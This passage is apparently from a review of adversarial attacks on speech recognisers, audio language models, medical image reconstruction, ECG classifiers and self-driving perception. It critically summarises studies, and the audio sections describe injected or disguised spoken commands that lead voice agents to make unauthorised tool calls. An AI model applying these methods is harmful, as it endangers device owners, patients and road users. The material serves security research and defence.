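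Other parts of the path need their own models. A filter that removes very low and very high frequencies can simulate cheap loudspeakers and microphones. Random time shifts are necessary because the recogniser's frames won't line up with the attacker's. For background noise, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) overlays recorded speech and white noise on its crafted music. MP3 compression blocks gradients, and Carlini and Wagner got around this with the same kind of substitution as Athalye and colleagues.

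Qin and colleagues tested their attacks in 100 simulated rooms that they had not used to design them. The masked clips that had worked perfectly as files failed every time. Clips optimised over many rooms produced the exact target sentence 63% to 65% of the time, and about 50% of the time with masking added. The recogniser transcribed only 31% of ordinary sentences perfectly in the same rooms, so by that measure the crafted clips were more reliable than ordinary speech. But the changes were now audible, and listeners reported noise in 83% of the masked versions, compared with 6% of the clean recordings. The clips still did not work fully through a real loudspeaker. Qin and colleagues say two other early attacks did, but those needed much larger perturbations, and one worked only for phrases of two or three words.

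### Playing the sounds for real

Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, played crafted clips from a portable speaker to a laptop's microphone. The attack had full knowledge of the recogniser, an open model, and used more than 700 simulated rooms. Leaving out one part of the simulation at a time shows what each part contributes:

| Simulation used to design the clip | Exact target text in 10 plays | Word error rate against the target |
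|---|---|---|
| Echoes, device response and time shifts | 4 | 9% |
| Without device response | 2 | 20% |
| Without time shifts | 1 | 24% |
| Without echoes | 0 | 87% |

All four clips used some masking, but people could still hear them as noise. Without masking, the full simulation gave no exact matches, and Protopopov concludes that masking unexpectedly made the attack stronger. A simpler explanation may be optimisation time. The program increased the masking only after the attack had worked in every simulated room, so the masked clip was optimised for 11.5 hours and the unmasked one for one hour.

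Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, attacked Qwen2-Audio, an open language model that accepts sound. They played noise from a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15 and gave the recording to the model, trying to make it output phrases such as "Hey Qwen". The attack succeeded 0% of the time when they ignored distortion and 100% of the time when they simulated time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands. Each rate is based on ten responses with different random seeds, so it measures how consistently the model responded, not how well the attack would work in different rooms. They did not report the distance between the laptop and the phone, or test a real assistant's wake-word detector or payment password.

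The clearest test on commercial assistants had a protective purpose. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) presents AudioShield, which alters a person's speech so that software can't transcribe it. The team played ten clips from a laptop to phones in a room of about 5.4 by 3.6 metres and counted a clip as protected if at least half of its characters came out wrong:

| Assistant | 10 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
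|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Amazon Alexa | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Apple Siri | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Each figure is the best of three plays, which overstates the method's success. AudioShield garbles text but does not control what replaces it, and ordinary noise can garble text too. Some rival methods did better at 20 cm than at 10 cm because room noise added errors. Tests like this therefore need a random-noise baseline, as radio tests do. Sadasivan and colleagues included one in their tests on audio files, where crafted noise made the model abnormally uncertain on 63% of clips, compared with 17% for random noise.

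### Assistants that act on what they hear

When a language model can use tools, an attacker can aim to get an instruction carried out rather than just to produce a false transcript. Chen and colleagues crafted clips for 13 open models and tested each with 100 user requests that had not been used to design the attack. Average success was between 79% and 96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour. They then took clips that had already worked on a related open model and sent them to three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral, where 41% to 65% led to unauthorised use of a tool. The rates for untested clips would probably be lower. All of these tests used digital files, which is realistic for an assistant that summarises an uploaded recording but provides little evidence about clips played through a loudspeaker in a room.

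In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) overlaid a spoken command on the user's own speech, which required no access to the model. They disguised the command in one of ten ways, such as a foreign language, unusual speed or an ultrasonic carrier. In tests with audio files and simulated tools, Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the injected command 69% of the time on average, the highest rate among 11 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack, so some of its apparent robustness came from often failing to carry out requests at all. Across all models, commands in a foreign language worked 72% of the time and whispered ones 6%.

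Liu and colleagues also tested real playback, including at distances beyond 2 metres, and found that attacks could still succeed. The disguised but audible speech held up better than the ultrasound, which depends more on the microphone's hardware. They repeated selected attacks with volunteers on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. These phone tests are stronger evidence about a deployed product than the file tests, but they cover only one device.

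### Who is speaking?

Speaker verification checks the voice rather than the words. A network turns a recording into a list of numbers that describes the speaker, and the software accepts the speaker if this list is similar enough to the one on file. The attacker only has to raise one similarity score above a threshold, which should be easier than making a speech recognizer output a chosen sentence.

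There is little evidence on optimised attacks against commercial verification systems. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) reports that by early 2025 major providers restricted or prohibited academic testing of their services. The team asked for permission but did not get it, so they tested public models and expect the results to carry over to commercial systems. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) used real playback for its recordings of 103 speakers, with three types of loudspeaker and three of microphone, but recorded in a soundproof studio at a distance of 0.3 metres, which isolates the effect of the equipment and excludes that of the room.

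*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested cloned voices on commercial verification platforms, using open-source software that needs only a few minutes of someone's speech. The platforms gave only partial protection, and detectors of synthetic speech did not generalise well to unfamiliar synthesis methods.

None of these studies compares the effort of cloning a voice with that of optimising a perturbation, but cloned and replayed voices seem easier to use in an attack. The attacker doesn't need to know the network's weights, and a recogniser that works in ordinary rooms will accept ordinary speech played there. If the assistant accepts commands from anyone, the attacker doesn't need to imitate a particular voice.

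### Does it matter if people can hear it?

A masking limit makes sense if someone nearby would hear the attack and stop it. If a phone is alone in a room, the attacker can play an ordinary spoken command, and a robustness test that allows only inaudible changes will miss that attack. Such a test will also miss audible attacks in recordings that software fetches and processes without anyone playing them.

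People nearby may hear a command without understanding it. Volunteers in Liu and colleagues' study found some of the injected commands hard to notice or understand during normal use. In a café, people can hear a sentence in a foreign language from a nearby table, but few would suspect that it was triggering their phone. The perturbation set for a voice assistant should therefore include ordinary speech by other people, at any loudness plausible where the device will be used.

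### What a voice may authorise

These results support letting voice alone start a timer or play music, where a mistake does little harm, but not authorise a payment, install software or send private data. Attack success rates of 40% or 60% are far too high for those uses, and a lower rate would not prove them safe either.

Asking the user to confirm an action helps. Voxtral-Mini, one of the open models that Chen and colleagues attacked, often asked the user before sending an email. An attack that had to read the calendar and then email its contents succeeded 59% of the time on that model, compared with 83% and 95% on two others. But an attacker who can play a command can also play a spoken "yes", so a tap on an unlocked screen or a typed PIN is safer.

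A liveness check is meant to confirm that a person is speaking at that moment. Asking for a random phrase stops a simple replay, but cloning software that can speak any text may pass. Processing the sound first can stop some optimised noise. Changing the sample rate by 20% or applying neural compression reduced the success of Sadasivan and colleagues' recorded noise to zero, though they expect attackers to adapt. Such processing would do little against a cloned voice, because it produces ordinary speech.

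Liu and colleagues propose software that separates overlapping sounds, compares the voices and blocks the request if a second speaker says meaningful words. This cut the success rate of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29% and of one high-frequency attack from 71% to 2%. It is less reliable if the attacker uses a recording or clone of the user's own voice. It also flagged at most 1.5% of harmless requests in traffic, on a bus, at a station and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting. The team suggests asking the user to confirm flagged requests.

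## How far can a small disturbance change a reconstructed scan or a heart-rhythm reading?

Some neural networks reconstruct images from a scanner's measurements, and others identify the heart's rhythm from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Attackers seldom tamper with these signals, but the signals also change when patients move, instruments add noise or hospitals replace their scanners. A false detail in a scan can look like disease, and a wrong rhythm reading can leave a patient untreated.

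### Filling in a scan

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which describe how an image varies, from broad shading to fine texture. A standard calculation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns a complete set of measurements into an image. Measuring takes time, so operators accelerate scans by skipping some frequencies. At fourfold acceleration, the scanner collects a quarter of the full set. Computed tomography (CT) scanners send X-rays through the body from many angles, and using fewer angles reduces the radiation dose.

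In both cases the measurements y depend on the image x through

y = A·x + noise

where the matrix A describes the scanner. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, but a fourfold accelerated scan supplies only 16,384 measurements, so many different images fit the same data. A reconstruction method has to choose one of them.

Classical methods choose an image that matches the data and is also simple in some defined sense, by minimising

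‖y − A·x‖² + λ·R(x)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. R measures complexity, and λ sets its weight. Total variation, a common choice for R, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours flat regions with sharp edges.

Training on thousands of earlier scans determines which kinds of images a learned method favours. A U-Net receives a rough image, made by setting the missing frequencies to zero, and outputs a cleaner one. VarNet, a stronger design, alternates between cleaning the image and adjusting it to fit the measurements more closely. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it, using the measurements as a guide, so different starting noise can produce different images from the same scan.

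### The price of recovering faint detail

The amplification of a reconstruction method F is the change in the image divided by the change in the measurements:

‖F(y + e) − F(y)‖ / ‖e‖

Suppose two images differ by 1 but their measurements differ by only 0.01. Any method that recovers both images exactly turns a change of 0.01 in the measurements into a change of 1 in the reconstruction, so its amplification is at least 100. If the method recovers each image only to within 0.1, its outputs still differ by at least 0.8, so the amplification is at least 80.

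*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves that every reconstruction method, classical or learned, faces a trade-off between accuracy and stability. The more accurately a method recovers two different images whose measurements are nearly identical, the more unstable it must be.

A reconstruction method with low amplification avoids this sensitivity but can't distinguish images whose measurements are nearly the same. If its amplification never exceeds 5, a difference of 0.01 in the measurements changes its output by at most 0.05. When such a method correctly shows a lesion that barely affects the measurements, it will also show almost the same lesion in an otherwise identical scan without one. Researchers call such realistic false details hallucinations. Gottschling and colleagues produced one by training a network to reconstruct a brain image with two artificial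 shapes added, using a fifth of the full measurements. The network then drew one of the shapes, a Mickey Mouse figure that did not register in the measurements, into an image of the same brain without it. It did not wrongly add the other shape, a thumb, which clearly changed the measurements.

Two images that produce the same measurements are a problem for reconstruction only if both are realistic. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) therefore consider only the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. If the two most different ones are a distance D apart, any reconstruction is at least D/2 away from one of them. Their theory also covers diffusion models, because it treats the output as a set of images and counts the error of the worst one. In a test on blurred handwritten digits, networks trained with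 more noise in the measurements added more false strokes, as the theory predicts. D is harder to estimate for MRI, because two images that fit the same measurements are rare in fastMRI, a large public collection of knee and brain scans. The method therefore often gives no estimate there.

### Attacks on learned and classical methods

In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), Antun, Renna and colleagues tested six networks for MRI and CT. Their attack searches for a small change to the image that causes a large change in the reconstruction. With one MRI network, a change too small to see produced false structures that a doctor would find hard to dismiss. With another network, a small heart shape that the team had drawn on a brain scan faded and then vanished as the perturbation grew.

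The team also added letters and playing-card symbols to images to test whether the networks would preserve small new details. One CT network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them, while the MRI network that was so sensitive to tiny changes preserved them well. Five networks could accept more measurements than they were trained for. When given the extra data, three produced worse images, one stayed about the same and only one improved.

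Antun and colleagues designed perturbations for neural networks and gave the same perturbed data to a classical method, which was unaffected. They concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions. But the classical method faced only a transfer attack, since the perturbations were not designed for it, and the attack's failure is weak evidence that the method is robust.

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, attacked both neural networks and total variation minimization. Total variation has no layers to compute gradients through, so they treated the steps of its solver as layers. They ran projected gradient descent from several random starts against it and against a selection of the more than 25 networks they had trained. On real knee images with about 17% of the full measurements, the networks had smaller errors than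 total variation under attack. Total variation blurred fine details, while the networks' images stayed sharp but showed tiny false vessel-like structures in the fat around the joint when perturbations were strong. A doctor can see that a blurred image is poor, so a sharp false detail may be more dangerous even when the total error is smaller.

Adding noise to the training data made a network much more robust in a test on handwritten digits. When the network was trained on noiseless measurements, its error rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the measurements' size, while the same design trained with random noise remained robust. Genzel and colleagues suggest that the networks in the earlier study were not trained with noise. A lack of training noise can't explain every failure, because Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP, the network that lost the heart shape, was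 trained with added noise.

Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, compared four reconstruction methods on ten knee images at fourfold acceleration: a U-Net, VarNet, a classical method, and a network that fits itself to each scan without training data. They designed perturbations against each method and applied each one to all four. Every method was sensitive to perturbations designed for it. Perturbations designed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the classical method, and vice versa, which explains how Antun and colleagues could find the classical method unaffected. The team did not rank the methods because an attack may find the worst perturbation for one method and miss it for another.

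In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) tried to make a false detail, a short white line, appear in the middle of fastMRI scans. They optimized the perturbation so that the output would match the line in a small region and the original reconstruction everywhere else. The table compares the average change in the rough image, which reflects the change in the measurements, with the average change in the network's output. A similarity of 1 means the outputs before and after the attack are identical.

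| Network and scans | Change in the rough image | Change in the reconstruction | Similarity of the reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knees, one coil | 1% | 17% | 0.95 |
| U-Net, knees, several coils | 2% | 23% | 0.82 |
| U-Net, brains | 1% | 76% | 0.68 |
| VarNet, knees | 2% | 42% | 0.93 |
| VarNet, brains | 1% | 10% | 0.98 |

The ratio of the two changes roughly measures amplification and ranges from about 10 to more than 50. The U-Net's brain results varied widely between scans, and a similarity of 0.68 suggests that much more than a short line changed. VarNet's brain images are more worrying in one respect, because they stayed so similar overall that a false line could easily escape notice. Buğday and colleagues found that standard quality scores could not separate images with false details from reliable ones. These scores also require a reference image, which a hospital doesn't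 have when it runs only the accelerated scan.

None of these attacks targeted a diffusion model. Genzel and colleagues did not test generative models but expected them to be about as robust as the networks they tested, because generative models typically make more use of the scanner's physics. With diffusion models, some researchers generate many images from one scan and treat the places where the images differ as uncertain. Iagaru and colleagues point out that this can fail if the model generates unrealistic images. A false detail that appears in every image would then look certain.

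False details also appear without any attack. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial reconstruction product, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was at least as good as the standard scan's in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts, some of which could be mistaken for disease. The accelerated scans differed from the standard ones in measurements and reconstruction, so these figures don't show how much the network contributed.

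### Tampering, noise, movement and a new scanner

Darestani and colleagues note that an MRI scanner is a closed system, and there is normally no attacker between its coils and its computer. Someone who broke into a hospital's network could alter the raw measurements, but they could also edit the finished image, which requires no knowledge of the reconstruction method. Worst-case analysis of reconstruction is therefore more useful for studying faults than attacks.

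Worst-case analysis gives a pessimistic picture of the effect of ordinary noise. With 16,384 measurements, the component of random noise in any one direction is typically only about 1/128 of the noise's total size. If a method amplified noise 100-fold in a single direction, that component would cause an error only about four-fifths the size of the total noise. In Genzel and colleagues' knee experiments, random noise as large as the strongest perturbations did not impair the networks in the same way. But Gottschling and colleagues show a case in which random noise made a network erase a feature of the image. They also prove that such failures have a probability above zero when a method is accurate on two images with nearly the same measurements, although that probability could be tiny. Engineers have to run the method many times with realistic noise to find out how often these failures happen.

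A patient's movement changes many measurements in a coordinated way, often by more than the small limit in these attacks. To study movement, an analyst should build the perturbation set from shifts and rotations of the body instead. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) takes a similar approach to errors in the set of frequencies the scanner measures. During training, the method searches for the most damaging sampling errors within a limit and adjusts the network to handle them. According to the paper, these errors do not simulate any specific scanner fault.

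A new scanner can change the data far more than any small perturbation. Darestani and colleagues took methods trained or tuned on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee scans from another collection, with slices 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. All the methods lost a similar amount of accuracy, and the best methods generally remained the best. VarNet was especially sensitive to the new scans' different resolution, so the team adjusted the data before comparing the methods. When they trained networks on knees and tested them on brains, some images contained false patterns left over from the missing measurements. Testing local robustness on the old scanner's data would not reveal either problem.

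### Changing a heart-rhythm reading

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a 13-layer network that sorts heart recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. The recordings come from a single pair of electrodes, like those made by smartwatches. The team trained the network on 90% of the 8,528 recordings from a 2017 competition, which last from 9 to about 60 seconds, and it classified the rest with 88% accuracy.

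Ordinary projected gradient descent gives itself away on these recordings. Its equal steps and clipping often push neighbouring samples to opposite limits. The trace then contains square corners that a heart doesn't produce. Han and colleagues instead optimised a hidden signal θ and added only a smoothed version of it:

x′ = x + average over i of (θ smoothed with Kᵢ)

Each of the five kernels Kᵢ replaces each sample with a weighted average of its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights over 5 to 19 samples. The attack computes its gradients through the smoothing, so the perturbation still works after it is smoothed.

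The smooth attack changed the network's answer on 74% of the test recordings it had originally read correctly. Two specialists compared 250 altered recordings with their originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 of the pairs showed the same class of rhythm. They then tried to tell altered recordings from real ones in 100 pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 95% of the time with ordinary projected gradient descent and 62% with the smooth attack.

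*ECGadv* (2019) reports a similar result with three cardiologists, who gave altered recordings the same labels as the originals. Most of the changes were in the valleys of the trace, but the cardiologists judged the rhythm from the intervals between peaks. They thought the instrument might have caused the small disturbances.

Han and colleagues also added random noise to their altered recordings and smoothed them again. The results were still adversarial for 87.6% of the recordings they had successfully attacked. The network's errors therefore fill whole regions around those recordings, but the experiment doesn't show how often noise from a real electrode would push a healthy recording into such a region. The introduction to *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* says that noise leads both clinicians and software to make errors, and that its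 effect on deep networks was not well understood.

Tampering is easier to imagine with heart-rhythm recordings than in a scanner. The recordings pass from a watch through an app to other software, and Han and colleagues suggest that someone might alter them to support a false insurance claim or bias a clinical trial. Their attack needs full knowledge of the network and access to the stored recording. They tested a network that had won a competition, so the 74% is not a failure rate for any product on sale.

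### How fast to scan, and what a clinician should check

These results are relevant to how far a hospital can safely accelerate a scan. Darestani and colleagues tested fourfold acceleration at a time when twofold was common in clinical practice. Limiting the acceleration factor is not enough to ensure safety, because the choice of which frequencies to measure also matters. Genzel and colleagues saw more false lines when they measured about 23% of the frequencies in parallel lines than when they measured 17% along spokes from the centre. This happened with both total variation and a neural network, although the two sets of scans also differed in other ways.

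Iagaru and colleagues describe how a radiologist could check whether a scan might miss signs of a particular disease. Software copies a lesion from another scan, keeps only the part that the measurements can't detect, and blends it into the patient's image. If the result still looks like a real lesion, the scan can't rule out such a lesion, and the patient may need a slower scan with more measurements. If the lesion becomes unrecognisable, the measurements would have revealed a real one. The check requires an accurate linear model of the scanner.

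Classical methods are not clearly more robust than learned ones, and the learned ones are more accurate. On 22 knee images with real abnormalities, Darestani and colleagues found that VarNet had the smallest errors around the abnormality, followed by the U-Net, the untrained network and the classical method. The sample is small, however, and every network in the fastMRI competition missed a torn meniscus in one image. A hospital that chooses a learned method should ask whether it was trained with noise, and retest it after changing scanners or scan settings.

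Clinicians can't usefully review the raw signal of an MRI scan, because people can't interpret a list of spatial frequencies by eye. Running a classical method on the same measurements is only a partial check. When Genzel and colleagues applied one such method, total variation, to data with a perturbation designed for a network, the same false ellipses appeared in the image because the perturbation had put them into the data. A separate scan of the same region is better evidence. In the Deep Resolve Boost study, other scans from the same examinations confirmed that suspicious spots in two patients were not lesions.

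A cardiologist, however, can read an ECG trace directly and would probably have caught most of the errors in Han and colleagues' test. Reviewing every recording from millions of watches is impractical, so a clinic might ask cardiologists to check only those the software flags as abnormal. That would prevent treatment based on a false alarm, but it would miss atrial fibrillation that the network had labelled as normal. Han and colleagues designed their attack to cause this error in patients with atrial fibrillation. A clinician should therefore read the trace of any patient with symptoms or a high risk of stroke, even when the software reports a normal rhythm.

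## Does fooling one sensor or detector make a vehicle act wrongly?

A self-driving car acts on its sensors within a fraction of a second, before a person could check the software's reading. But a wrong detection does not always lead to a wrong action, because several stages of software lie between a sensor and the brakes. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete driving system.

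### From the sensor to the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers and traced how errors move through a typical vehicle. A detector finds objects in each camera image or lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), and fusion combines the results from different sensors. A tracker links detections across frames to give each object a path and a speed. A predictor extends those paths into the future, a planner chooses where the car should go, and a controller steers and brakes. Most of these stages also use the car's own position, which localisation works out.

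Trackers compensate for brief detection errors by continuing an object's path when the detector misses it in a frame, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to succeed in many consecutive frames. Ordinary engineering choices also provide safeguards. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, smooths each path before prediction and may skip prediction for objects that are barely moving. One published attack placed objects around a parked car so that a predictor expected the car to pull out, but Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo would make no prediction for that car.

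The same stages can amplify an error that lasts. Faking an object right in front of a car is hard with lidar, because a nearby object returns a dense cloud of points. Faking one farther away is easier, and if it appears to be moving towards the car's path, the predictor may place it in front of the car a moment later and the planner may brake hard. Zhang and colleagues changed only the label of a nearby car in recorded driving data, switching it to "motorcycle" for half a second. Although the detector had found the car in every frame, the tracker deleted its path and started a new one, which was too short for the predictor to use. Because the team injected the wrong label directly, the experiment shows how this software reacts to the error but not how easily an attacker could cause it.

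Some newer systems replace most of the chain with one large network. *ReasonBreak* (2026) attacked two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out its reasoning, in closed-loop tests. Attacks on the planned path succeeded in 72% of cases on the first version and 48% on the second. Some drives were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the attacks made the vehicle leave its lane or the road sooner. According to *AD²* (2026), few researchers have tested the robustness of such systems in a closed loop.

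### Thirty tests on four commercial cars

Many cars on sale use a camera to read traffic signs and show them to the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether published attacks could hide signs from four such car models. The paper labels them C1 to C4 and identifies them only as four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

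C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack. The team chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between detectors in the physical world. They designed each attack on two public detectors, printed the resulting patches and stuck them on real signs. This gave 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. The team drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. Without patches, every car recognised its signs every time.

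| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The two successful patches both fooled C2's stop-sign function in all three runs. The other four patches failed on that function, and none of the six hid a speed-limit sign from C2. FTE had fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper but fooled none of the cars tested here. A patch can therefore fool one car in every run and have no effect on another, and its success rate on public detectors is a poor predictor of whether it will fool a particular car.

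Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That is generous, because it counts every car sold by all five brands, and the team tested only one model each from four of them. The camera also had far more time to recognise the sign than it would on a road, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at the test speed of 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. Attacks that hide signs might therefore do better at normal speeds. However, the team measured only what the car displayed, so even the two successes show only that a driver would get no stop-sign warning. The tests did not establish whether a car would drive through the junction.

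### Cars that store a sign

To find out why the attacks worked so poorly, the team held up a real sign in front of each stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still treated the sign as present. They had stored its type and position and cleared them only after passing the sign's location. An ordinary tracker, by contrast, keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

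This storage makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed every time, because one detection is enough for the car to store it. To show a false sign, the attack has to succeed only once:

hiding a sign: pⁿ

showing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

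With n = 10, an attack that hides the sign in each image with probability 0.9 succeeds overall with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. An attack that creates a false sign in each image with probability 0.1 succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Ranking the two attacks by success rate per image alone would therefore put them in the wrong order.

The measures that Wang and colleagues propose also allow for distance and speed. They divide an approach of length d into k segments and measure the attack's success rate fᵢ in each. If the car travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, it has m = d/(v·t) chances, and

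hiding success = Π over segments i of fᵢ^(m/k)

For false signs, they replace each fᵢ with 1 − fᵢ and subtract the product from 1. The team applied the hiding formula to printed stop signs, using attacks with full knowledge of the detector and averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and a range of storage times:

| Attack | Images in which the sign was hidden | Estimated success if the car stores signs |
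|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 57% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87% | 45% |
| FTE | 48% | 5.2% |

RP2 does badly because it rarely works at close range. It hid the sign in every image from 25 to 30 metres away but in only 10% of images from 5 to 10 metres, where a car can still detect and store the sign. For transfer attacks on six other public detectors, the average fell from 39% to 13%.

Both the simple and full formulas multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the chances are independent, and they usually aren't. Successive images show the same patch on the same sign in the same light, so an attack that works in one image will probably work in the next. If the outcomes were perfectly linked, ten chances would be the same as one, and the two attacks in the example would succeed 90% and 10% of the time instead of 35% and 65%. Real cases probably lie between these extremes. In the tests on cars, each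 of the 30 combinations either worked in all three runs or failed in all three, which suggests that fixed features of the patch and the car matter more than random variation between runs.

Storage can't fully explain the cars' resistance either. C1 resisted every patch without storing anything, and two patches fooled C2 even though it stored signs. C1's detector may differ too much from the public ones for these attacks to transfer. Wang and colleagues describe storage as only one potential major factor.

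The team did not try adversarial false signs on the four cars. On public detectors, SIB's hiding attack succeeded in about three times as many images as its false-sign attack when both had full knowledge of the detector. The formulas give the opposite order, 45% for hiding and 88% for the false sign. The storage test also suggests a simpler threat that needs no adversarial pattern. Showing an ordinary sign for one second made three of the cars act as if it were still there a minute later.

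### Stripes that change the distance

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses a short way apart. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the size of this shift, called the disparity, gives the depth:

depth = focal length × distance between the lenses / disparity

Suppose a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart. An object 10 metres away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels between the two images. Software measures the disparity by searching the second image for the patch that best matches a patch in the first. If the object is a fence whose bars repeat every 4 pixels, several patches match almost equally well. A match that is off by one bar changes the disparity to 12.4 or 4.4 pixels, and the fence appears to be 6.8 or 19 metres away.

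*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can use repeating patterns to control this error. The patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer on the ZED2, a popular commercial stereo camera. In a real driving test, half a second of the pattern triggered emergency braking in a widely used driving system, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. The attack exploits how stereo cameras sample and compare images, and it requires no gradients or knowledge of a network's weights. Three neural networks for depth estimation had a weakness similar to that of the two classical algorithms tested.

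In the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), research lead Sara Rampazzi says that the errors can also happen naturally, without an attacker, and the article gives the stripes of a fence as an example. She adds that sudden hard braking could endanger the vehicles behind. The driving test demonstrated false braking. An obstacle that appears 20 metres farther away than it is might be more dangerous, but the published summary reports no collision test for that case.

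Other faults in the optics can have a similar effect. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) placed a scratched glass cover over one lens of a commercial stereo camera and left the other lens clean. Part of the scene then appeared as a dense false surface much closer to the camera. The clean lens could not correct the error, because the camera needs both images to calculate depth.

### Lidar at driving speed

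A lidar fires a laser pulse and times the echo. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds later means the object is 15 metres away. An attacker with another laser can send false echoes or drown out the real ones.

In early experiments, false echoes alone were not enough to create a fake obstacle. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that injecting points in various shapes failed to create one in Apollo, because a real car produced many more points over a much wider angle than the equipment could inject. The attackers needed adversarial optimisation to find small clusters of points that the detector would mistake for a vehicle. Equipment has since improved, and *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a system that can inject thousands of points. Attacks that remove objects depend even less on the detector,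 because they flood the receiver with so many false returns that the real object's points disappear from the scan, leaving the software nothing from which to detect it.

Newer lidars randomize the timing of their pulses, which defeats attacks that must predict the next pulse. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, which checks that an echo matches the pulse the lidar sent. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but the features also make attacks harder.

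*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, tests attacks on the lidar of a moving car from up to 110 metres away. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian standing beside the lane. Earlier experiments had not gone beyond 5 km/h. The team used two recent lidars, a Livox Horizon and a Hesai AT128 with pulse fingerprinting, and the Hesai required a stronger attack. The table gives the share of scans in which a detector missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures taken at 60 km/h.

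| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. The Horizon result is serious because the detector almost always missed the pedestrian until it was too late to stop. For the AT128, Sato and colleagues report a success rate of 50% at 20 to 30 metres. But the detector missed the pedestrian just as often at that distance without an attack, so the figure is no evidence that the attack had any effect there. The attack clearly worked from farther away. In a separate outdoor test with the lidar and target stationary, the stronger attack hid a car from another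 fingerprinting lidar 12 metres away in 98% of scans over 15 seconds.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a small vehicle that was driving itself with Autoware, an open-source system. Normally it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into the car at 5 km/h. When the team injected a false wall instead, the vehicle stopped from 15 km/h and stayed still until the attack ended. Its detector grouped nearby points into objects without using a neural network, so adversarial training would not have helped. This experiment is the clearest evidence that fooling one sensor can make a vehicle act wrongly, but the vehicle was slow and had an older lidar with a predictable firing pattern. The tests at 60 km/h used newer lidars but had a human driver, and no experiment in the study combined high speed, a recent lidar and a car that brakes for itself.

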